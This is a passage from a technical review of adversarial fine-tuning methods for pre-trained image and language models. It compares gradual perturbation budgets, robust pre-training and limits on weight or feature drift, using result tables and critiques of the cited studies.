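Ngnawé and colleagues found that such failures are common when the new task is difficult and has little data. They adapted six networks, none of them pre-trained to be robust, to five tasks: recognising aircraft variants (100 classes), dog breeds (120), car models (196), bird species (200) and the everyday objects in Caltech-256 (257). Four were pre-trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and the other two were CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions. The researchers gave each network a new output layer with random weights and let training change every weight in the network.

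With the budget fixed at 4/255, learning began only after about 10 epochs on Caltech, 25 on cars and more than 30 on aircraft. Swin, a transformer that processes an image in small windows, reached a final clean accuracy of 80.0% on Caltech, 60.2% on cars and 7.7% on aircraft. Larger budgets delayed learning further, and some runs never passed 5% clean accuracy in 50 epochs.

Much smaller perturbation budgets also reduced clean accuracy. In tests of Swin and a ViT, a budget of 1/255 lowered it by up to 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and a budget of 4/255 lowered it by at least 10 points on every task.

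Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that strong perturbations distort the features the network needs to learn the new task. The losses for Swin on the car task fit this account. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss but raised the adversarial loss, so the two goals conflicted near the pre-trained weights. With a fixed perturbation budget, the adversarial loss hardly fell for the first 20 epochs, and the clean loss stayed almost equal to it. During those epochs the network was still close to guessing, so an attack could barely lower its accuracy.

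The delay correlates strongly with the final loss of accuracy, but this does not prove that one causes the other. A difficult task could both delay learning and lower final accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause.

The delay also helps explain why earlier studies had more success with a fixed budget. Singh and colleagues' networks had already been trained on the task. Mo and colleagues' ViT-B had not, but it was trained on CIFAR-10, an easier problem with 50,000 training images for only ten classes, so each epoch gave it many updates.

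### Raising the budget gradually

Ngnawé and colleagues' remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and brings in the attack gradually. The budget at epoch t is

- ε(t) = 0, if t < T₁
- ε(t) = ε_target · (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁), if T₁ ≤ t < T₂
- ε(t) = ε_target, if t ≥ T₂

The runs last 50 epochs, with T₁ set to 12 and T₂ to 37. With a target of 4/255, the budget at epoch 22 is 10/25 of the target, or 1.6/255. The first 12 epochs amount to pre-training on the same task, in addition to the network's general pre-training.

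The schedule can also save computation, because the first 12 epochs need no attack. If the other 38 use a seven-step attack, a run takes 316 passes per image instead of 400. The saving in hours may be a little smaller. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) found that fine-tuning a Swin took 13.5 hours with a seven-step attack and 2.3 hours without one. The attack therefore made training about six times as long, rather than the eight times implied by the number of passes.

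The table gives some of Ngnawé and colleagues' results at ε = 4/255.

| Network and task | Clean, fixed budget (%) | Clean, gradual (%) | Robust, fixed budget (%) | Robust, gradual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, aircraft | 6.4 | 58.6 | 2.8 | 13.2 |
| Swin, aircraft | 7.7 | 73.8 | 4.8 | 32.0 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 2.8 | 90.9 | 1.6 | 74.1 |
| ViT, birds | 42.8 | 73.4 | 15.1 | 23.6 |
| Swin, Caltech | 80.0 | 85.4 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
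| ConvNeXt, birds | 76.3 | 85.2 | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech | 67.5 | 76.6 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| ConvNeXt, dogs | 68.9 | 78.4 | 31.6 | 26.3 |

The gradual schedule, Epsilon-Scheduling, raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and task, and robust accuracy in 21. The nine exceptions were all on Caltech, birds or dogs, where the fixed budget had already worked fairly well. Epsilon-Scheduling therefore rescues runs that would otherwise fail, but in other runs it can lower robustness while raising clean accuracy. Expected robustness rose even for ConvNeXt on dogs, from 50.6% to 53.2%.

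At 8/255, the fixed budget failed much more often, and the gradual schedule gave higher robust accuracy in 27 of the 30 combinations. The robustness gains do not seem to come from a weak test. When Ngnawé and colleagues used AutoAttack on the Swin they had adapted to aircraft at 4/255, its robust accuracy fell only from 32.0% to 31.4%.

The gradual schedule's benefit depends heavily on the order of its attacks, not just their lower average strength, and strong attacks do the most harm early in training. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the schedule with one that draws a random budget between zero and the target for each epoch, so that both average about half the target. On aircraft, Swin reached 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy with random budgets, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% with the gradual schedule.

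The next table shows how the timing affected Swin on cars, again with a target of 4/255.

| Attack begins (T₁) | Full budget reached (T₂) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2 | 31.9 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 | 40.3 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 | 47.3 |
| 12 | 37 (standard schedule) | 84.7 | 43.2 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 | 35.8 |
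| 25 | 50 | 84.3 | 24.8 |

Reaching the full budget later mostly helped clean accuracy and hurt robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues based the standard schedule's timing on other measurements, mainly of Swin on aircraft, so it is unsurprising that the schedule was not the most robust choice for cars. Compared with that schedule, starting the attack at epoch 5 and reaching the full budget at epoch 25 raised robust accuracy by 5.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. The researchers also tried an automatic version that starts increasing the budget once validation accuracy levels off. It had nearly the same clean accuracy as the standard schedule but somewhat lower robustness.

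The worst result in the table came from switching at epoch 12 from no attack to the full budget, after which accuracy collapsed and did not recover. Yet Jeddi and colleagues and Singh and colleagues also went straight from clean training to a full-strength attack, and their networks learned well. The learning rate may explain the difference. Both groups began the adversarial stage with small weight updates and increased them over several epochs, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues switched in the middle of a run, when the updates were probably still large. Lowering the learning rate just before the switch could test this explanation.

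Every run in Ngnawé and colleagues' study starts from pre-trained weights, so the study shows how to use such weights but not whether they work better than random ones. Adding random-weight runs with only a fixed budget would not settle this, because gradually increasing the budget can help those networks too. Ngnawé and colleagues cite earlier findings that it improved vision transformers trained from scratch but did little for ResNets. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that gradually strengthening the attack often raised clean accuracy but did not consistently improve robustness. A fair test would train each architecture from both starts, once with a fixed budget and once with a gradually increasing one. It should also include ordinary training from each start, because with so few images the random start would probably do much worse even without an attack.

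## Starting from a model pre-trained to be robust

A developer can also use adversarial examples during pre-training. Usually, the developer runs min-max training on ImageNet, replaces the last layer, which assigns the classes, and adapts the network to a new task with more adversarial training. The new last layer starts from random weights, but the layers below it already react less to small changes in the pixels.

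The extra computation is in the pre-training. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, estimated that adversarial training takes at least ten times as long as ordinary training. With the two-step attack that Singh and colleagues used, it takes about three times as many passes through the network. But the pre-training only has to be done once. Salman and colleagues published robust ImageNet weights in 2020, and other researchers have since reused them for many tasks. An epoch of adversarial fine-tuning takes the same amount of computation from robust weights as from ordinary ones, so a developer who finds suitable robust weights needs no extra computation.

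Robust pre-trained models are often unavailable. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that nearly all widely used public models are non-robust. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, nobody had yet published robust versions of small networks (5 to 10 million parameters).

### Early gains over training from scratch

Hendrycks and colleagues shrank ImageNet images to CIFAR size and adversarially trained a network on them. They then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five epochs. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.8% and 24.3% after 100 epochs of adversarial training from random weights. Clean accuracy differed by no more than 0.2 points. Non-adversarial pre-training gave no substantial robustness.

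The gain hardly depended on ImageNet containing objects similar to those in CIFAR-10. Removing 153 related classes lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by only about one point. Much of the robustness also carried over when Hendrycks and colleagues kept the pre-trained layers fixed and adversarially trained only the last layer. That network reached 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the network trained from scratch.

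That network was a weak baseline, though. It classified attacked training images perfectly, so it had overfitted badly. Jeddi and colleagues reached 51.7% under a similar attack by training normally on CIFAR-10 and then adversarially for ten epochs. Up to half of the 11.6-point gain might therefore be possible without robust pre-training.

In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) pre-trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, without labels, so extra data can't explain their gains. The network had to solve puzzles, such as working out how far an image had been rotated or which patch was missing, while an attacker altered the images to make it fail. After adversarial fine-tuning, the best network pre-trained on a single puzzle was 3.8 points more robust than one trained adversarially from scratch, and 1.3 points more accurate on clean images. It reached its best robust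 accuracy after 50 epochs instead of 99, apparently not counting pre-training.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried ordinary and adversarial training in both pre-training and fine-tuning. Most of the robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning, and robust pre-training mainly made the fine-tuning faster.

### The claim that robust pre-training is indispensable

In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) went further and called robust pre-training "indispensable" to robustness on a new task. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, from three starting points. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a ten-step attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, both in percent.

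| Starting weights | Everyday objects (Caltech-256) | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.0 / 31.8 | 12.4 / 3.7 | 7.3 / 3.6 |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 64.7 / 39.9 | 53.3 / 19.7 | 42.0 / 13.3 |
| Robust ImageNet | 75.9 / 48.4 | 65.7 / 26.6 | 60.1 / 19.8 |

Starting from robustly pre-trained weights gave the best robustness and accuracy throughout. Calling these weights "indispensable" still seems too strong. On the bird dataset, they raised robustness by 23 points over a random start, but ordinary pre-trained weights raised it by 16.

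The TWINS method is designed to keep more of the robustness a network acquired in pre-training. It changes batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread over the current batch of images. TWINS runs two copies of the network that share their weights outside this step. One copy rescales with the means and spreads recorded during robust pre-training, and the other uses those of the new images. Each copy trains on half of every attacked batch, and only the second is used for predictions after training. TWINS raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.2 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.2 points across five tasks, although robust accuracy fell slightly on two of them.

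Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, looked at a different problem. They found that the two terms of the TRADES loss pull the network's weights in nearly unrelated directions during fine-tuning. AutoLoRa therefore uses adversarial images to train the main network and clean images to train a small low-rank branch. The branch is a correction to the main weights, built from pairs of thin matrices, with less than 5% as many parameters. The loss is

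λ₁ · L(branch, clean image) + (1 − λ₁) · L(main network, altered image) + λ₂ · KL

where KL measures how far the main network's predictions on the altered image are from the branch's predictions on the clean one. This last term passes on what the branch has learned about clean images, so the developer can discard the branch after training. If the branch classifies a share a of the clean training images correctly, λ₁ is 1 − a and λ₂ is 6a. At 20% accuracy the two weights are 0.8 and 1.2, and at 90% they are 0.1 and 5.4, so the emphasis moves from clean images to altered ones.

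AutoLoRa was 0.3 to 3.0 points more robust than TWINS under AutoAttack on all six tasks with both networks tested. With the smaller network, a ResNet-18, it was slightly less accurate on clean images on every task. Xu and colleagues picked the best epoch of each run by its score on the test images, so all these figures are probably a little high.

They also started all three methods from a ResNet-18 with ordinary pre-training. The next table compares ordinary pre-training with robust pre-training at 4/255, again giving clean accuracy and then robust accuracy at 8/255.

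| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-100, ordinary start | CIFAR-100, robust start | Textures, ordinary start | Textures, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 30.6 / 13.3 | 58.6 / 30.1 | 23.9 / 7.2 | 47.9 / 23.5 |
| TWINS | 57.2 / 26.2 | 63.0 / 30.4 | 25.7 / 8.7 | 49.1 / 24.9 |
| AutoLoRa | 56.4 / 27.2 | 62.1 / 32.7 | 26.5 / 9.6 | 48.7 / 27.3 |

Both special methods made up for most of the ordinary starting model's disadvantage on CIFAR-100, but neither did so on textures, possibly because the texture set has fewer than 3,000 training images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-100. Even very weak attacks in pre-training helped a great deal. With a pre-training perturbation budget of only 1/255, TRADES reached 26.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 23.6% on textures.

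In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a robust Swin transformer on Caltech-256 without adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell to 0.2% when they updated all the weights but was 47.1% when they trained only the last layer, so the robustness survives if later training doesn't change the features.

Their method, RoLI (robust linear initialisation), uses this. It first trains only the last layer on adversarial images, then adversarially trains the whole network. The second stage starts with a trained last layer instead of a random one and can use a smaller learning rate. Averaged over five tasks, RoLI raised the Swin's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.0% and its robust accuracy from 40.0% to 46.3%.

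Much of that comes from the dog breeds, where clean accuracy rose from 65.9% to 91.6% and the first stage alone did just as well. The dog dataset's photographs come from ImageNet, so the network had probably seen many of them in pre-training. Without dogs, the average gains are 3.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.6 of robust accuracy. RoLI also needs two rounds of adversarial training, though Zhao and Bagchi found that a one-step attack, which takes less compute, works about as well in the first.

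RoLI's first stage fails when it starts from an ordinary pre-trained model. The table shows Hua and colleagues' results from adversarially training either all the weights or only the last layer, starting that layer from random weights. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Network and weights trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary start | CIFAR-10, robust start | Caltech-256, ordinary start | Caltech-256, robust start |
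|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, all | 87.9 / 50.5 | 89.3 / 51.6 | 52.8 / 25.9 | 71.0 / 36.7 |
| Swin, all | 87.5 / 51.8 | 93.0 / 59.1 | 62.7 / 34.8 | 77.4 / 49.1 |
| ViT, last layer | 53.0 / 0.2 | 84.4 / 35.8 | 53.8 / 0.5 | 79.4 / 48.2 |
| Swin, last layer | 42.1 / 1.6 | 84.2 / 37.3 | 25.9 / 0.6 | 81.8 / 54.5 |

Training only a new last layer evidently cannot make fragile features robust. When all the weights were trained, models with ordinary pre-training did much better, and the ViT on CIFAR-10 came within about a point of its robustly pre-trained counterpart. Far more pre-training data did not make up for the lack of robust pre-training here. A CLIP ViT pre-trained on around two billion captioned images reached only 37.2% clean and 5.3% robust accuracy on Caltech-256.

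### A benchmark of 40 pre-trained networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* complicates the claim with tests of 1,440 configurations, which combine 40 pre-trained networks, six datasets, two losses (ordinary min-max training and TRADES) and three ways of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning updated all the weights for 50 epochs, all the weights for five epochs, or only the last layer for 50 epochs. Five of the networks had robust pre-training, all on standard ImageNet. Most of the others had ordinary supervised pre-training, some on much larger datasets, and a few were pre-trained without labels or from captions.

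Every model was trained against a ten-step attack at 4/255. On each dataset, it was then tested on clean images, on images with everyday damage such as blur and snow, and against three attacks, each with a different measure of how much the image changed. The evaluation apparently used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks on each test image, which is easier than the usual test, where a model must withstand all four.

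For each way of fine-tuning, this gives 30 tests of 80 combinations of network and loss. The researchers mainly ranked the combinations by Borda score, which gives a combination one point for every other combination it beats in each test, up to 2,370 points. They also added up each combination's 30 accuracies to get a sum score, with a maximum of 30.

Robustly pre-trained networks took the top three places after five epochs of full fine-tuning, and the top eight when only the last layer changed. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth, and ConvNeXt-B, a larger version of ConvNeXt-T, came first with ordinary supervised pre-training on ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21k). It had a Borda score of 2,281 and an average accuracy of 66% over the 30 tests.

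Even the best combinations performed poorly in the two restricted settings, averaging 26% accuracy with five epochs and 30% with only the last layer trained. Borda scores can also be misleading in these settings. The combination ranked tenth in the last-layer setting averaged 1.8%, about what random guessing would give on these datasets. It probably ranked that high because 18 of the 30 tests are attacks, and a model that guesses can beat one that is accurate on clean images but gets everything wrong under attack.

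The results for average accuracy are more mixed. The next table, calculated from the sum scores, pairs each robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture, also pre-trained on standard ImageNet. Each cell gives the result of starting from the ordinary network, then from the robust one, using whichever loss worked better for each.

| Architecture | All weights, 50 epochs (%) | All weights, 5 epochs (%) | Last layer, 50 epochs (%) |
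|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7 / 55.4 | 21.4 / 11.2 | 18.7 / 11.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 / 49.0 | 18.4 / 25.8 | 14.6 / 25.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6 / 39.3 | 10.9 / 22.0 | 11.6 / 20.6 |
| DeiT-S (small transformer) | 28.0 / 44.0 | 18.0 / 12.7 | 9.9 / 30.4 |
| ViT-B | 41.7 / 30.9 | 13.9 / 9.5 | 14.5 / 5.8 |

Starting from a robust model gave better results in all three settings only for ResNet-50, and worse results in all three only for ViT-B. Poor tuning may explain some of this, because the hyperparameter search was limited to 140 minutes per configuration, which allowed fewer trials for the large networks. The averages also include results on clean images and images with common corruptions, where a model with ordinary pre-training can score well without being robust to attacks.

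### The choice of loss and the size of the network

TRADES did better than ordinary min-max training overall, and the top ten combinations after 50 epochs all used it. Its advantage grew with network size. It helped convolutional networks and networks that mix convolution with attention more than it helped pure transformers.

The researchers also suggest changing the loss between robust pre-training and fine-tuning, because the best robust network used a different loss in the two stages on five of the six datasets. However, all five robust networks were pre-trained with ordinary min-max loss, so changing the loss always meant fine-tuning with TRADES, which was better in general. Five out of six is also weak evidence. The paper gives a p-value of 0.041, but a fair coin comes up heads at least five times in six about 11% of the time.

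Moving from medium networks (25 to 30 million parameters) to large ones (80 to 90 million) raised the average Borda score by 12% with robust pre-training and by 43% with ordinary supervised pre-training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* concludes that robust pre-training of larger networks may bring limited returns, partly because the medium ones already performed well.

The groups being compared contain different mixes of architectures, though. The large robust group contains only ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, and ViT-B did badly. Within the ConvNeXt family on standard ImageNet, the same calculation gives the opposite result, with a gain of 32% with robust pre-training and 13% with ordinary pre-training.

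### Why the results differ

The number of weights that can change explains part of the disagreement. If most of the network stays frozen, its robustness has to come from pre-training, as Hua and colleagues' last-layer results show. Full fine-tuning can build robustness into ordinary features if it lasts long enough. Similarly, CLAW's robust pre-training for code summarisation lost some of its lead once all the weights could change.

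Training time also matters, but it cannot be the full explanation. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, and Hua and colleagues for 20 to 60. These runs were about as long as the benchmark's longest, and both groups still found a clear advantage for robust weights.

Architecture may account for more. *TWINS* tested a ResNet-50, and robust weights also did better for that network in the benchmark. The networks that did well when started from ordinary weights were mostly newer and larger.

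The eight combinations that ranked above the best robust one had also all been pre-trained on datasets larger than standard ImageNet. When ConvNeXt-B was pre-trained only on standard ImageNet, the robust version ranked ninth and the ordinary version tenth, so robust pre-training was no worse on equal data. More data did not help every network equally. With TRADES, a ConvNeXt-B pre-trained with CLIP ranked fourth and a ViT-B pre-trained with CLIP ranked thirtieth, which makes Hua and colleagues' poor result with a CLIP ViT less surprising.

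The three studies that favour robust weights also trained at a larger budget (8/255) than the benchmark (4/255). A larger budget makes learning from ordinary weights harder, although Epsilon-Scheduling can recover much of the lost clean accuracy. On Caltech-256 at 8/255, Ngnawé and colleagues' ordinarily pre-trained Swin reached 80.3% clean and 38.7% robust accuracy with Epsilon-Scheduling, while Hua and colleagues' robustly pre-trained Swin reached 77.4% and 49.1% without RoLI. The two studies used different data splits and attacks, but the gap in robustness is large enough to suggest that robust weights still help at this budget.

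The benchmark covers only small datasets, with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images, and networks of up to 90 million parameters. It includes no networks trained from scratch, so it cannot show how much either kind of pre-training improves on that. It also has no robust network pre-trained on ImageNet-22k. Fine-tuning one alongside the winning ConvNeXt-B at both budgets would show whether robust pre-training still helps when the ordinary network no longer has the advantage of more data.

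## Limiting how far adversarial training changes a pre-trained model

Robust pre-trained weights are scarce, so most developers have to start from ordinary ones. Adversarial training can overwrite the useful features in those weights, as Jia and colleagues suspected it did in their code summariser. Several methods therefore limit how much adversarial training can change the model.

Even ordinary fine-tuning can reduce robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k on five image tasks, using seven methods and no adversarial training. One method updated every weight, one trained only the last layer, and five trained small parts of the network or small additions to it. They attacked the models throughout fine-tuning with a budget of 1/255. Robust accuracy tended to rise early and then fall, while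 clean accuracy kept rising. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy peaked at about 25% after about 400 weight updates and ended near 10%, while several methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 updates.

Robust accuracy rises at first because the new last layer starts with random weights, and a model that guesses can't have high robust accuracy. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that it later falls because the model first uses its pre-trained features, then picks up fragile evidence from the new task, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task. A developer could stop training when robust accuracy peaks, but that only picks another point on the same curve.

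To compare whole curves, they measured the area under each method's Pareto frontier, which they built from the accuracies the method reached during fine-tuning. Updating all the weights gave a below-average area on all five tasks, but training only the last layer, which changes the model least, was worse still. Training only the bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output) worked best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Compacter, which adds small trainable modules around the attention layers, worked best on the three harder tasks. So where a model changes seems to matter as well as how much, at least without adversarial training.

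### Staying close to the original outputs

The obvious limit is a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the old ones. But a small change to one weight can alter a model's behaviour more than a large change to another. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, compared the models' internal features instead. Their method, RIFT, adds a third term to a TRADES loss:

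L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) + α · C

For text i in a batch, the new term is

C = −log( exp(sim(s′ᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(s′ᵢ, tⱼ)) )

Here s′ᵢ is the new model's features for the altered text, tⱼ is the frozen original model's features for clean text j, and sim is a learned measure of similarity. The sum covers only texts with the same label. C is low when the new model's features for the altered text are more similar to the original model's features for its clean version than to those for other texts of its class. Including texts with other labels would push all the texts apart, which works against grouping them by label. Doing so lowered robust accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

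The table gives results for BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with general pre-training. One task is to judge whether a film review is positive, and the other is to judge how one sentence relates logically to another. The attack replaces words with near-synonyms. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial, no limit | RIFT |
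|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, reviews | 93.1 / 38.1 | 78.1 / 74.8 | 78.3 / 77.2 |
| RoBERTa, reviews | 94.9 / 42.1 | 80.1 / 70.3 | 84.2 / 73.5 |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 89.2 / 40.1 | 79.4 / 75.7 | 80.5 / 77.5 |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 91.3 / 43.4 | 87.1 / 82.6 | 87.9 / 83.5 |

(For BERT on reviews without the limit, another table in the paper puts clean accuracy at 74.6%. That is slightly below the same model's accuracy under attack, so 78.1% seems more likely.)

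RIFT raised both measures in all four cases. Dong and colleagues also varied the balance between clean and robust accuracy for BERT on reviews, and RIFT's whole curve lay above those of the other adversarial methods, so it gave a better trade-off, at least for this model and task. The improvement is modest, though, because RIFT still lowered clean accuracy on reviews by 11 to 15 points. A penalty on weight distance did less well. For BERT on reviews, it lowered accuracy under this attack by 0.9 points and raised it under another by 0.8.

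Image encoders allow a more direct limit. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, which another system can use to classify or describe it. An earlier method called FARE makes an encoder robust without any labels, by minimising

max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ the frozen original. This pulls the embedding of an attacked image towards the original embedding of the clean one. With large budgets, however, the clean embeddings drift away early in training and clean accuracy drops sharply. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, added an explicit limit on that drift:

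‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖φ₀(x)‖²

Suppose an embedding has length 10 and ρ is 0.1. Its squared length is 100, so the squared drift may be at most 10. A drift of 2 is within the limit, because its square is 4, and a drift of 4 is over it, because its square is 16. To enforce the limit, LORE adds a penalty to FARE's loss:

λ(x) · ( ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² − ρ · ‖φ₀(x)‖² )

A small second network sets the penalty weight λ(x) for each image x, and this weight is never negative. Training raises λ(x) for images over the drift limit and lowers it for images within the limit, so the penalty is strongest where the encoder has drifted too far.

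Both methods trained a CLIP encoder on ImageNet images. The next table gives average accuracy (%) on 13 datasets that neither method used in training.

| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 54.1 | 26.7 | 9.4 |
| LORE, trained at 2/255 | 57.0 | 29.6 | 10.8 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 44.7 | 30.1 | 18.2 |
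| LORE, trained at 4/255 | 50.2 | 35.0 | 22.5 |

LORE was better on every measure at the same training budget. Khodabandeh and colleagues also trained one series of encoders with different values of ρ and another with a fixed penalty of varying strength in place of the limit. LORE had the better trade-off between accuracy and robustness throughout, so its advantage over the fixed penalty doesn't depend on one particular setting.

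Khodabandeh and colleagues point out that limiting how far the encoder can change can't, in theory, lower the best achievable adversarial loss, because every encoder that meets the limit was already available without it. The limit can still raise robustness, but the gain has to come from how training goes in practice. They think the limit steers training away from poor local minima of the loss.

Some of LORE's gain may come from differences in training other than the limit. LORE updates the encoder five times on each batch, which the researchers found worked better than updating it once. They trained FARE for the same number of epochs, but apparently with one update per batch. They also report that LORE often reached a given robust accuracy in less time, which suggests that extra training doesn't explain the whole gain. FARE also used its full perturbation budget from the start, and in one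 run at 8/255 it ended with 26.5% clean accuracy, compared with 70.5% for LORE. Raising the budget gradually, as Ngnawé and colleagues did, might have prevented such low accuracy without any limit.

LORE did not always improve both clean accuracy and robustness. With the small version of DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone, training at 4/255 with LORE raised clean accuracy from 69.2% to 77.3% but lowered accuracy under attacks at 2/255 from 51.2% to 50.0%. Most developers would accept that trade-off.

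### Updating fewer weights

A developer can also freeze most of the network. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each pre-trained weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction:

W + B · A

Training changes only A and B, two thin matrices. If W is 768 by 768, it has about 590,000 weights. With a rank of 32, B is 768 by 32 and A is 32 by 768, so the correction has about 49,000. (AutoLoRa's low-rank branch is a correction of this kind, but AutoLoRa doesn't freeze the main network.)

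In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to adapt a ViT-B from ordinary ImageNet weights to CIFAR-10, training only on adversarial images. They had noticed that ordinary and adversarially trained networks differ most in layer normalisation, which rescales the values entering each block. Their own version therefore puts a trainable normalisation step before each LoRA correction and adds corrections to the network's first and last layers. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

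| Weights trained | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8 | 48.3 | 11.2 |
| LoRA | 84.1 | 45.1 | 8.1 |
| FullLoRA | 87.2 | 47.0 | 8.4 |

FullLoRA gained 4.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.3 points of robustness. This comparison may overstate its advantage, because Mo and colleagues' fully trained ViT-B, with the same budget and number of epochs, was as robust as the model FullLoRA was compared with and had 85.5% clean accuracy. Against that ViT-B, FullLoRA gains only 1.7 points of clean accuracy for the same loss of robustness. On CIFAR-100, it gained almost no clean accuracy and lost 1.7 points of robustness. FullLoRA seems to come close to the best trade-offs between robustness and clean accuracy that full training achieves, with about 5% as many weights to train and store.

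Language models show a similar loss of robustness. The method in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains at most 0.02% of the parameters and needs about 30% less computation per step than a method that updates the full model, but it produces a less robust model. Updating few parameters may be more useful when data is scarce. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports that, with few examples and noisy text, adversarial training helped this approach much more than it helped full fine-tuning.

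Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, argue that LoRA restricts training in the wrong way. Their method, SAFT, adds no new matrices and instead updates a small selection of the original weights. It first runs one epoch of adversarial training and gives each weight θᵢ a score, the average size of its gradient on attacked images:

sᵢ = mean of | ∂L(f(x + δ), y) / ∂θᵢ |

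SAFT then selects the 5% of weights with the highest scores and sets a mask m to 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Each later update is

θ ← θ − η · (m ⊙ ∇L)

where η is the learning rate and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the unselected weights never move.

Part of the evidence for this choice comes from a masking test, in which Wang, Ding and Wang set some of a ViT-B's weights to zero after full adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Zeroing a random 5% of the weights lowered robust accuracy from 43.6% to 39.5%, while zeroing the 5% with the largest adversarial gradients lowered it to 3.7%.

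That test shows that the selected weights matter, but not specifically for robustness, because clean accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 29.8%, and a model that fails on clean images will fail on attacked ones too. Resetting the selected weights to their pre-trained values instead of zero would show more directly whether the changes made by adversarial training make the model robust.

A second experiment is more convincing. Training only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients on clean images gave 54.3% clean and 25.4% robust accuracy, while SAFT's selection gave 82.6% and 44.4%. However, all the selections used the same learning rate. Weights with small gradients change slowly, so the other selections might have done better with a higher rate.

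The table compares SAFT with LoRA and with training all the weights. All the networks started from ordinary ImageNet pre-training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network, dataset and loss | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, min-max | 85.0 / 41.2 | 79.5 / 38.6 | 82.6 / 41.6 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10, min-max | 83.1 / 40.5 | 75.6 / 35.0 | 78.1 / 38.5 |
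| Swin-B, CIFAR-10, min-max | 72.0 / 35.9 | 67.3 / 29.9 | 67.4 / 33.2 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100, min-max | 64.1 / 22.6 | 60.8 / 19.8 | 62.6 / 21.8 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet, min-max | 58.8 / 14.9 | 55.5 / 4.9 | 54.4 / 14.3 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 86.2 / 41.4 | 86.3 / 38.0 | 87.0 / 41.0 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, MART | 75.9 / 44.7 | 66.7 / 38.0 | 70.7 / 40.5 |

SAFT was more robust than LoRA in every row and more accurate on clean images in all but one. But the LoRA baseline may be too weak. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 for LoRA and 0.1 for full training, while Wang, Ding and Wang seem to have used 0.04 for everything. This difference could explain why LoRA raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in one study and lowered it by more than five points in the other.

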